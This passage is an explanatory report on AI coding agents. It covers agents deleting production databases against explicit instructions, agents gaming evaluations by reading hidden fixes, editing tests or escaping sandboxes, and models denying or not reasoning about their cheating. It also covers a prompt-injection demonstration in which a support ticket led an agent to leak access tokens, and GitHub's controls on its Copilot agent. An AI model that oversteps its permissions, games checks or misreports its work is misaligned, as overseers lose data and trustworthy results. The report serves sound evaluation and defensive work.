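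Nothing in Replit's software enforced either freeze. The agent could read the instruction, but its permissions had not changed. Its development work and the live app also shared one database, which SaaStr says Lemkin had not realised. Any command that could delete test data could therefore delete the real records.

The Replit deletion is a borderline case for this subject because the agent gained no capability. It already had write access to the live database, by design, and used it although Lemkin had told it not to. OpenAI's model and the PocketOS agent, by contrast, both found access that nobody had meant them to have. The deletion is evidence about whether an agent obeys an explicit instruction and about the danger of granting excess authority, but not about whether an agent can find new authority for itself.

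### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to SaaStr, Replit improved its rollback function and gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked.

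Separating the databases addressed the cause most directly, because it did not depend on the agent following instructions. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent reads live data from a read-only copy. Users can still edit live records by hand.

The agent can still affect the production database indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app can remove that column from production too. Replit flags changes that might destroy data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval before applying them. But the user has to understand the warning. For example, if a column has only been renamed and the user fails to confirm this, publishing deletes its data.

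Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Changing the default protected new apps first, but some existing apps kept sharing databases until Replit shut down the shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his records.

Replit's changes only partly resolved Lemkin's complaint. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze, since users still couldn't stop the agent from making changes once it resumed work. The new separation at least limits the damage an agent can do if it breaks a freeze.

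### Similar deletions in 2026

Other users lost databases the following year. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his while updating a website with Claude Code. The best-documented case is the deletion of PocketOS's data at Railway on 24 April 2026. Jer Crane published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

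Crane reported that one request deleted the production database and all the backups of that volume. Railway kept those backups on the same volume as the data, so they did not protect against the volume's deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The data loss, like Lemkin's, was not permanent.

The "confession" in Crane's title was the agent's answer when he asked it to explain itself. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, the agent misjudged the scope of the command. But this explanation has the same weakness as the Replit agent's, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our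 production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of details supplied by the chatbot.

Replit's remedy of separating test data from live data protects the live data only if the agent's credentials are separate too. PocketOS already kept staging separate from production, but the agent could reach a token that worked on both.

### The Supabase connector

An agent can also misuse its database permissions on behalf of an outsider. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with a connector from Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. The connector lets a coding agent query and change a customer's database. Developers might ask the agent to investigate a fault or summarise recent activity.

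General Analysis built a mock customer-support system with row-level security, but the coding agent connected with a key that bypassed it. The testers posed as a customer and submitted a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. When a developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets, it followed those instructions, reading a private table of access tokens and copying the contents into the ticket, where the customer could see them.

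The agent was a confused deputy, using its own permissions on the customer's behalf. Its key permitted every query, so PostgreSQL did not block any of them. The weakness was prompt injection, in which a model treats text from a stranger as an instruction from its user. General Analysis demonstrated the attack on a system built for the purpose and did not report a theft from a real customer.

A Supabase engineer replied that the company had already begun recommending read-only connections and surrounding query results with text that discourages the model from obeying instructions inside them. The engineer said the published attack no longer worked after these changes, but called them mitigations and described prompt injection as an unsolved problem. Supabase also advises developers to connect agents to development projects rather than production data.

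A read-only connection would have stopped the agent from copying the tokens into the ticket, but the agent could still have read them, and an agent with a web browser or an email account might have had another way to send them out. If the agent had used an account subject to suitable row-level security rules, it could not have read the tokens, whatever instructions the ticket contained.

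## Coding and cyber tests: how to score an unintended route

Tests of AI agents usually produce a percentage score. When an agent gets the right result by an unintended route, as OpenAI's o1 model did through the Docker interface, testers can count the run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. This hardly matters for one run among a hundred tasks, but by 2026 some models were taking unintended routes so often that the scoring choice could change a headline result more than twentyfold.

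### Version history in SWE-bench Verified

The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether agents can repair real software. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, each checked by human reviewers for a clear description and correct tests. Every task comes from a bug in an open-source project that a programmer later fixed. According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, which is what the project's maintainer would have seen at the time. After the agent writes a repair, a program checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and that the tests that already passed still do.

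These projects keep their code in Git, which stores every version along with the programmers' notes on what they changed. Copying a project with Git normally copies its whole history. The benchmark's builders set each project back to the version just before the fix, but the copy still contained the later versions. An agent could find them with Git's ordinary history functions and read the fix it was supposed to write.

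In 2025 the benchmark's maintainers learned that some agents had done this. As in the o1 test, the mistake was in the test environment, and the maintainers issued a fix.

The maintainers thought the effect on scores was negligible. One said the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs and did not change the overall trends. But the team had made only a quick initial search and had no automatic way to check the runs already on file. The estimate may well have been right for the agents of 2025, but it was closer to an informed guess than a measurement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter setup for the group's own runs, which deletes all history after the date of the bug report and gives the agent no network access.

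Later tests give a better idea of how large the effect can be. In 2026 Cursor, which makes the coding tool that PocketOS used, studied agents on two newer benchmarks of the same kind, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It reran both benchmarks with the history cut to a single version and network access limited to sites that supply software components. On SWE-bench Pro, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to below 60%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

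The code's history alone does not explain these drops. Agents had searched it in 9% of the runs Cursor examined, and in other runs had looked up the fix online. Some of the loss may also come from removing resources an honest programmer would use, such as earlier versions of the code and online documentation. Still, 14 points is a lot on this benchmark, and Vaughan (2026) notes in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that companies make product decisions on single-digit gains. Vaughan also summarises experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which some models went straight to the version with the fix and hardly looked at the rest of the code.

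An environment can also reveal that a fix exists without containing it. Cursor describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a small program for handling structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine, but that copy dated from after the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that the problem was already solved and went looking for the solution.

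### Is reading the history good engineering?

Programmers facing an unfamiliar bug often read the code's history to learn when and why the code changed, and an agent that never did so would be less useful to work with. If another programmer has already fixed the bug in a later version, a sensible engineer adopts that fix, because writing a new one wastes time and may introduce new errors. On this view, the agents behaved competently, and the benchmark's designers were wrong to expect them to ignore information they could see. Unless their instructions ruled out later versions, the agents also broke no explicit rule.

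The argument is convincing for earlier history, but for later history its strength depends on what the score is for. SWE-bench puts the agent in the position of a maintainer before anyone had written the fix. A company that wants to know whether an agent can repair its unsolved bugs learns little from runs in which the agent copied a solution, because its own bugs have no solution to copy. If the company has a backlog of old software with known problems, an agent that is good at finding existing fixes may be what it needs.

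Testers can keep most of the realism by removing only the Git history that comes after the bug. Superconductor, which runs its own comparisons of coding agents, began doing this after it caught agents searching for the original fix. It keeps the history up to the starting point, deletes the rest and blocks direct access to the web, so agents can still use Git as programmers do. Cursor's single-version history is safer, but it removes legitimate evidence along with the answers.

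Deleting history does not remove solutions that a model saw in training. In February 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons why it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. First, the tasks come from public projects, so models may have been trained on the solutions. If a model reproduces a memorized fix, the record of its run shows no suspicious search. Second, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leaked or memorized answers therefore raised some scores, while faulty tests lowered them.

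### Three ways to count the same runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 40 in the intended way, passes 15 by an unintended route and fails 45. If the testers count those 15 runs as failures, the score is 40%. If they count them as passes, it is 55%. If they drop them, 85 runs remain and the score is 40/85, or 47%.

The 40% figure measures how often the agent did the task as designed. It is a cautious measure of skill, because the agent might have completed some of the other 15 as designed if the shortcut had not been there. The 55% figure measures how often the agent got the result by any means in this particular environment. That matters to a security team, since a real network may also have open interfaces that an intruder would use. But the figure is a poor forecast for environments without the shortcut.

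The 47% figure is an estimate of how the agent would score with the shortcut closed. Let *x* be the share of the 15 tasks that the agent would then have solved honestly. If closing the shortcut changes nothing in the other runs, the score would be 40 + 15*x* per cent, which is between 40% and 55%. Dropping those 15 runs gives the same result as setting *x* to 40/85, the success rate in the remaining runs. This assumes that the 15 tasks are as hard for the agent as the rest.

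There is usually no reason to believe that. If the agent takes shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, *x* is close to zero and 40% is the better estimate. If it takes them to save effort on tasks it could have done anyway, the true figure is nearer 55%. Testers can find out by closing the shortcut and rerunning those 15 tasks. If the agent solves six of them, the score is 46%. Cursor reran whole benchmarks this way.

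Whichever score they choose, testers should also report the 15 successes that came by an unintended route. A score of 55% alone doesn't show that these made up 27% of the successes, and 40% alone doesn't show whether the agent failed 60 times, or failed 45 times and used an unintended route in the other 15.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under all three rules. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes.

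To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *b* sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard tools.

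| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

The results differ much more than 40%, 47% and 55% do, because a horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. To find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, testers need longer tasks that it usually fails. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes, the estimate was well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Dropping those runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

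METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its usual rule gave the narrowest interval, but even that interval's upper bound is eight times its lower bound. The rule also counts any cheating METR missed as an honest success, and it scores every detected case as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR added that the prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so other instructions might have produced different figures for the same model.

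METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research work, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but OpenAI's scores could also reflect unintended routes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

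METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible. It reasoned that if OpenAI and outside testers could catch this much, they would probably catch worse tendencies too. A model that cheated far less might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. On that argument, a fall in the rate of detected cheating is not good news by itself.

### AISI's study of five models

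The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often agents try unintended routes in its hacking tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers capture-the-flag tasks like those OpenAI used for o1. Each task had a defined scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI defined cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that serves as a shortcut to the goal. AISI's use of the word does not imply an intention to deceive.

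All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. The two Anthropic models had lower rates, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%.

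Small differences between these rates mean little. If the 475 runs were independent, a rate of 14.1% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could easily explain the gaps among the OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the real margins are wider.

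AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. It took this to mean that the details of a model's training matter more than its raw ability.

Models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer, and attacked or tried to gain higher privileges on systems other than the target, including the one they were running on. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, with GPT-5.6 Sol searching most. The Claude models more often tried to get around their sandbox restrictions. In one run, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model's attempts triggered a security alert at AISI.

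To review so many runs, AISI used a second language model as a monitor. The monitor read each run's reasoning and actions, then labelled individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. For example, if a monitor caught 60% of cases and raised no false alarms, a detected rate of 12% would correspond to a true rate of 20%.

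AISI also has staff review the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the scores it has reported. It acknowledges that this assurance has limits, and a successful attempt that nobody noticed would not appear in the record.

Asking the models about their attempts did not work well as a check. They did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may reflect a real misunderstanding in some cases. Such answers are hard to interpret, because the model may be making an excuse or may have read the scope differently from the person who wrote it.

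The models' written reasoning was not much better. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In one run, the model did consider whether using the management interface of a cluster (a group of linked computers) would break the rules, then took a different prohibited action.

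AISI's single rate combines events that call for different responses. A model that looks up a solution through an open web connection is using a powerful feature, and the tester can stop it with a network filter. If a model breaks out of a sandbox through a software flaw, the tester has to patch the flaw. Gaining higher privileges could involve a feature, a flaw or a careless setting. Two models could therefore both have a rate of 10% even if one does nothing worse than search the web and the other attacks the machine it runs on.

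The definition also groups breaking a written rule with stepping outside a scope that the model may have misunderstood. Because AISI counted attempts, a harmless search that found nothing counts the same as an attack that nearly worked. The breakdown by type of action helps with some of this, but it does not separate features from vulnerabilities.

METR's definition of cheating covers bugs in the test environment and disallowed strategies. Under a strict reading, an agent that used an administrative function that worked as intended, but that no instruction mentioned, might not count as cheating. Under AISI's definition it would, as long as the function was out of scope. The o1 run is a case where this difference could matter a great deal. Cheating rates from the two organisations are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

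For each case, a more useful record would show whether the route was a feature, a misconfiguration or a vulnerability, whether a written rule forbade it, and whether it worked. Testers already need most of this information to decide what to repair.

### The effect of stating the rules

The models broke the rules of AISI's tasks in roughly one run in ten. AISI did not run the same tasks without rules, so the rules may still have helped. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied the instructions and measured the difference.

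The researchers took 349 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written descriptions. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the test was changed to expect 3. No honest solution could pass, so the researchers could count every pass as cheating without using a monitor. Each task came in two versions. One changed a single expected answer, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one.

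By default, the agents could read and edit the tests. Some edited them despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result. The agents did this with file permissions the researchers had given them and ordinary features of the programming language, without needing a security flaw.

On the LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, the researchers compared four sets of instructions. Changing the wording from loose to strict cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and OpenAI o3's from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much weaker on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% on those tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%.

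All four sets of instructions on the simple tasks forbade changing the tests, so the results don't establish that a clear prohibition works on simple tasks and mostly fails on complicated ones. The loosest set also told the agent to pass every test, which made its orders contradictory, and an agent that special-cased a test was arguably following them. The contradiction can't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed the order to pass. The strictest set also ruled out shaping the code to fit flawed tests and told the agent to stop and explain the problem if it found such a test.

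Permission to stop seems to matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help when they found an error in the task. On the conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. An agent that can hand back an impossible task can follow its instructions without faking a success. It may also give up on some tasks it could have solved, but the researchers found this effect was relatively small.

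Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but it also hurt the agents' honest performance on the original tasks. Read-only access restored that performance and prevented edits. It helped most with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop an agent from tailoring its code to a test it could read. Read-only access applies least privilege on a small scale, and it has the same limit here as a read-only connection in the Supabase case.

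Testers cannot assume that the runs they drop resemble the ones they keep, because the study gives mixed evidence on whether agents could have solved the tasks without shortcuts. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were easy in their original form, which suggests that many shortcuts replace work the agent could have done. But agents also cheated somewhat more when they could submit several times and see which tests had failed, perhaps because they turned to shortcuts after an honest attempt failed. Under those conditions, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

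*ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheated more, but AISI found no such trend. The two studies used different models and tasks, and even in *ImpossibleBench* the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI's explanation, that training matters more than ability, fits both sets of results.

Automated monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the harder SWE-bench tasks. They missed one case because the agent's explanation presented its change as necessary for compatibility with older software. These figures don't directly measure the performance of AISI's monitor, which had a different task, but they are a reason to take its "lower bound" seriously.

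An impossible task is an extreme situation, so the percentages do not predict how often agents cheat at ordinary work. The differences between conditions are more informative. A cheating rate depends on the model and on its instructions, permissions and chances to stop, so results are hard to compare when a test report leaves those out.

### A head start on AISI's hardest range

Sometimes the unintended route is open in every run. In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must plan and carry out a complete attack. AISI wanted to find out whether models could find and exploit a way into a carefully designed company network that had no deliberately planted route (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

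OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429.

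Along with the result, AISI disclosed that a misconfiguration in the range had given the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the models could reach protected services without first taking over the machines on the network's edge. They still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI described this as a position of assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold inside the network.

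None of the three scoring rules works here, because every run began with the extra access. Counting the runs as failures would give both Astra models a score of zero, dropping them would leave no data, and counting them as ordinary successes would suggest that the models had broken in from outside. AISI kept the successes and narrowed its description of what the models had succeeded at. Security testers often start from a foothold on purpose, so the result has a clear meaning, even though AISI planned to measure something else.

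It would also be unfair to call this cheating. According to Zorz, the agents received only a goal, so they had no stated limit on where to begin. AISI made the error, which seems to have removed only the first stage of the attack. To complete the rest, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds if that model had the same head start, because it still failed.

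The error does affect another of AISI's claims. Thesis9 quotes the institute as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they showed. That is a fair reading for an attacker already inside a network like this one, and more time or better tools could well improve the results. But the runs do not establish a floor for an attacker who starts outside, because no model had to get into the network from there.

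Other conditions made the attack easier than it might be on a real network. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. The testers had also disabled a Windows protection for stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The testers chose or accepted these conditions in advance, whereas the extra access was a mistake. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

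## Continuous-integration hooks: the limits GitHub puts on its coding agent

In the cases so far, an agent's command took effect at once. An agent can also write a file that another program acts on later. There are many chances for this in software projects because much of the routine work starts automatically when a file changes.

Most programming teams keep their code on a shared site such as GitHub, with one repository for each project. A programmer usually makes a change on a separate branch, then opens a pull request to propose merging it into the main version. Continuous integration is the practice of building and testing each change automatically. GitHub's service for this, GitHub Actions, runs workflows, which are lists of instructions stored in the repository with the code. When somebody submits a change, the service starts a temporary computer, copies the project onto it and runs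 the commands in the workflow. Some workflows only run tests, while others publish the finished program, which requires passwords, signing keys or publishing rights that the person who made the change may not have.

A hook is an instruction to run something when a particular event occurs. A workflow is a hook that often runs when new code arrives. Git can run hooks on a programmer's machine when someone saves a new version, and some code editors can run them when someone opens a project. Hooks can also help control agents. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, teams can use them to log what GitHub's agent does or to scan its work for security problems.

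### Delayed execution with another party's permissions

Suppose an agent can write files only inside one project and has no passwords. If it changes a test, a continuous-integration job may run that test an hour later on a different computer, with access to the job's passwords. The agent's sandbox does not cover that computer, and the agent may have finished its task by then. The job exists to run the project's tests, so no one has exploited a flaw.

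This is a delayed form of the confused deputy problem, because the job later uses the project's credentials to run code that a contributor wrote. According to a post on Enggist about GitHub's agentic workflows, a single trust domain shared by all the steps "is a feature for deterministic automation", but it can greatly increase the damage if one of the steps is an untrusted agent.

In 2026, one agent used automatic jobs at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another, in a test at AISI, tried to get code merged into a real project. Anyone who restricts an agent to writing files has to know which programs will read those files and what permissions those programs have.

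### Where the agent may write, and who may instruct it

GitHub publishes the limits on its agent, Copilot cloud agent, which it called Copilot coding agent until about April 2026. A user gives the agent a task, often by assigning it an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests). The agent works for up to 59 minutes on a temporary computer supplied by GitHub Actions and can open a pull request with the result.

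According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent can change only the repository it is working in, and only one branch there. This is normally a new branch, but if somebody asks for help on an existing pull request, the agent writes to that pull request's branch. It can't write directly to the main branch. In June 2025, GitHub let the agent write only to branches reserved for it. Because it can now write to the branches of existing pull requests, reviewers may find its changes mixed with a colleague's.

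The branch limit keeps an agent's mistake from going straight into the version that everyone else builds on. It doesn't stop automatic jobs from running the code on the agent's branch, and it doesn't restrict what the agent can read in the repository. Administrators can configure Copilot to ignore certain files, but the cloud agent can still see and change them.

The agent responds only to people with write access to the repository. Since August 2025, one of these people must also mention the agent by name before it acts on a pull request comment. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced this change, which lets colleagues leave each other notes without the agent treating them as commands. People without write access cannot give the agent orders, but they can write text that it reads, such as a bug report. GitHub filters out hidden characters, which makes concealed instructions harder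 to plant but does not block visible ones. Teams can also set up automations that start the agent when somebody opens an issue, and in a public project that person may not have write access.

One earlier limit was more or less accidental. The agent could not sign its commits, so it could not contribute to repositories that accept only signed commits, which are saved changes with cryptographic proof of who made them. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* announced in April 2026 that the agent now signs every commit. Investigators can therefore trace its work more reliably, but the rule no longer blocks the agent for teams that had relied on it alone. *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page from GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, is out of date on both signing and branches. An administrator who relied on it would think the agent more restricted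 than it is.

### Approval before automatic jobs

By default, GitHub does not run a project's workflows on the agent's changes until someone with write permission approves. GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, because workflows may have access to secrets. The approver is supposed to read the changes first, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* recommends particular care with changes to the workflows.

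In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip the approval step for the agent's workflows. Approval is still required by default. GitHub warns that skipping it may give unreviewed code from the agent write access to the repository or access to its workflow secrets.

The branch limit then loses much of its value. The agent still cannot write to the main branch, but a job that runs the agent's code may be able to if its permissions and the project's rules allow it. The agent could therefore gain a power nobody meant to give it, even though every component worked as designed.

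Keeping the approval step does not close the route completely, because it covers only jobs that run on the agent's changes before the merge. Once somebody merges those changes, the project's workflows handle them like any other code, so the protection can be lost if that person merges without checking carefully.

### Secrets and network access

GitHub gives the agent its own category of secrets, called Agents secrets. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* states that the agent cannot use the secrets a project has stored for its ordinary workflows. Administrators previously had to put the agent's secrets in the GitHub Actions settings. GitHub moved those secrets automatically when it created the new category.

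This separation prevents the agent from receiving a publishing password just because the project has one. But whenever the agent works in a repository, it receives every Agents secret configured there, whatever its task, which is a small-scale form of ambient authority. GitHub masks the values in the agent's logs, so people who read the logs can't see them, but the agent still can.

GitHub passes one group of secrets only to connectors, the programs that link the agent to outside services, so the agent can use a service without seeing its password. As with the Supabase connector, the agent can still request anything the password permits, unless the connector adds its own limits.

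GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* announced that the new category lets an organisation share one secret across any or all of its repositories. Administrators don't have to copy the secret, and they can choose which repositories receive it. If they choose all of them, a password meant for one project is available to the agent in every other project. This is the same kind of excess access as with the PocketOS token.

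A firewall limits the agent's internet access by default. It allows the addresses that the agent needs to work with GitHub, along with a recommended list of sites that supply software packages. If the agent tries to reach another address, GitHub blocks the request and adds a warning to the pull request showing the address and the command that tried to reach it. These warnings are useful to anyone studying agents because they record failed attempts.

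GitHub says the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not connectors or the steps that prepare the agent's computer before work begins. It also says that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall. Because the firewall works by address, it offers little control over what an agent does at an allowed site.

Until April 2026, administrators managed the firewall separately for each repository. GitHub then let organisations turn it on for all their repositories and stop individual repositories from adding exceptions (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Unless an organisation uses these settings, each repository's administrators can still switch the firewall off.

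### Who may approve the agent's work

Many teams require at least one colleague to approve a change before anyone can merge it. One person could get around this rule by asking the agent for code and then approving the result. In July 2025, GitHub did not let people approve pull requests that they had started by assigning an issue to the agent. Under the current rule they can approve them, but their approval does not count towards the required number. Both versions keep a second person involved, but only in repositories that require approvals.

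Since September 2026, Copilot's code-review service, which is separate from the cloud agent, has been able to act as the second reviewer in place of a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that the service's approval could count towards the requirement. The feature is in preview and is off by default. Administrators who turn it on can choose which parts of a repository Copilot may approve, and new commits cancel its approval, as they do with a human reviewer's.

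A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including the cloud agent. Administrators who turn approvals on should check whether those approvals count for these pull requests. If they do, one Copilot product could write a change and another could give the required approval.

Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reprints GitHub's figures on how many real issues the review service finds. In live use, the cheapest of three versions found an estimated 57%, and the most thorough found 67%. GitHub counted an issue as real only if a person or an AI reviewer had spotted it, so including the issues everybody missed would probably lower both shares. The figures also cover only ordinary mistakes, and a change written to look harmless could be harder to catch.

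GitHub combines several AI reviewers. If each independently had a 60% chance of noticing a bug, two would catch it 84% of the time, three 94% of the time, and eight almost always. The most thorough version uses eight reviewers, drawn from three models, but still misses about a third of known issues. Some bugs must be much harder to notice than the example assumes, or the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. GitHub found that repeated reviews by the same model brought little improvement after the third.

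GitHub also offers Agent Merge, in which Copilot fixes failing workflows and other obstacles to a merge. An agent can make a failing test pass by repairing the code or by weakening the test, and agents in *ImpossibleBench* often weakened the test. A reviewer who sees only that all the tests passed would not know which the agent had done.

### Controls for any project

The other main controls predate coding agents and also apply to human contributors. GitHub issues each job a temporary token for working with the repository. If the token is read-only, a test job can fetch the code but cannot change it, whatever commands the tests contain. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* lists the token's permissions among the settings that limit what an agent can do through workflows.

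Projects have been slow to use such limits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. This suggests that a job running an agent's code will often have excess permissions, though the figure alone does not show how much harm they could do.

GitHub recommends least privilege for the token used to set up the cloud agent's computer, but says this setting does not apply to the agent's own operations. Someone who restricts only that token may wrongly think they have limited what the agent can do.

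A project can also protect its workflow files by requiring a particular person to approve any change to them. This stops a contributor from quietly adding a job or giving an existing job more permissions. This protection is incomplete because a workflow usually runs other programs in the repository, such as tests and build scripts, and a contributor can edit those to change what a job does without changing the workflow file.

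The third control is to withhold secrets until someone approves their release. GitHub lets a project attach secrets to a deployment environment, such as the live website, and name people who must approve a job before it can use those secrets. Ordinary tests can still run without approval, so this takes less of people's time than approving every job. How much it helps depends on whether the approver reads the code the job will run.

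### Trusted programs on a programmer's own machine

The same problem exists outside continuous integration. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, reports on four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In each, trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on files that agents had written inside it.

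The makers disagreed about how to treat these cases. Cursor treated its cases as vulnerabilities and fixed them. OpenAI fixed one in Codex and paid a high-severity bug bounty. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their rating, because an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project.

Two other replies, both about an agent's access to Docker's management interface, the same feature as in the o1 test, came closer to calling the behaviour intended. Miner (2026) writes in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* that OpenAI called the report informational, a label companies normally use for reports that need no fix, and that the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation. Cursor changed its product in response to the same finding.

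The patch test therefore gives different results for similar behaviour, depending on what each maker says its sandbox is for. Access to Docker breaks a company's promise that an agent cannot affect the rest of the machine, but it is a feature if the company has told users in its documentation to expect it, and users then have to restrict it themselves. Docker had nothing to fix in either case. PostgreSQL's developers had a similar argument with security researchers over where the boundary around a database lay.

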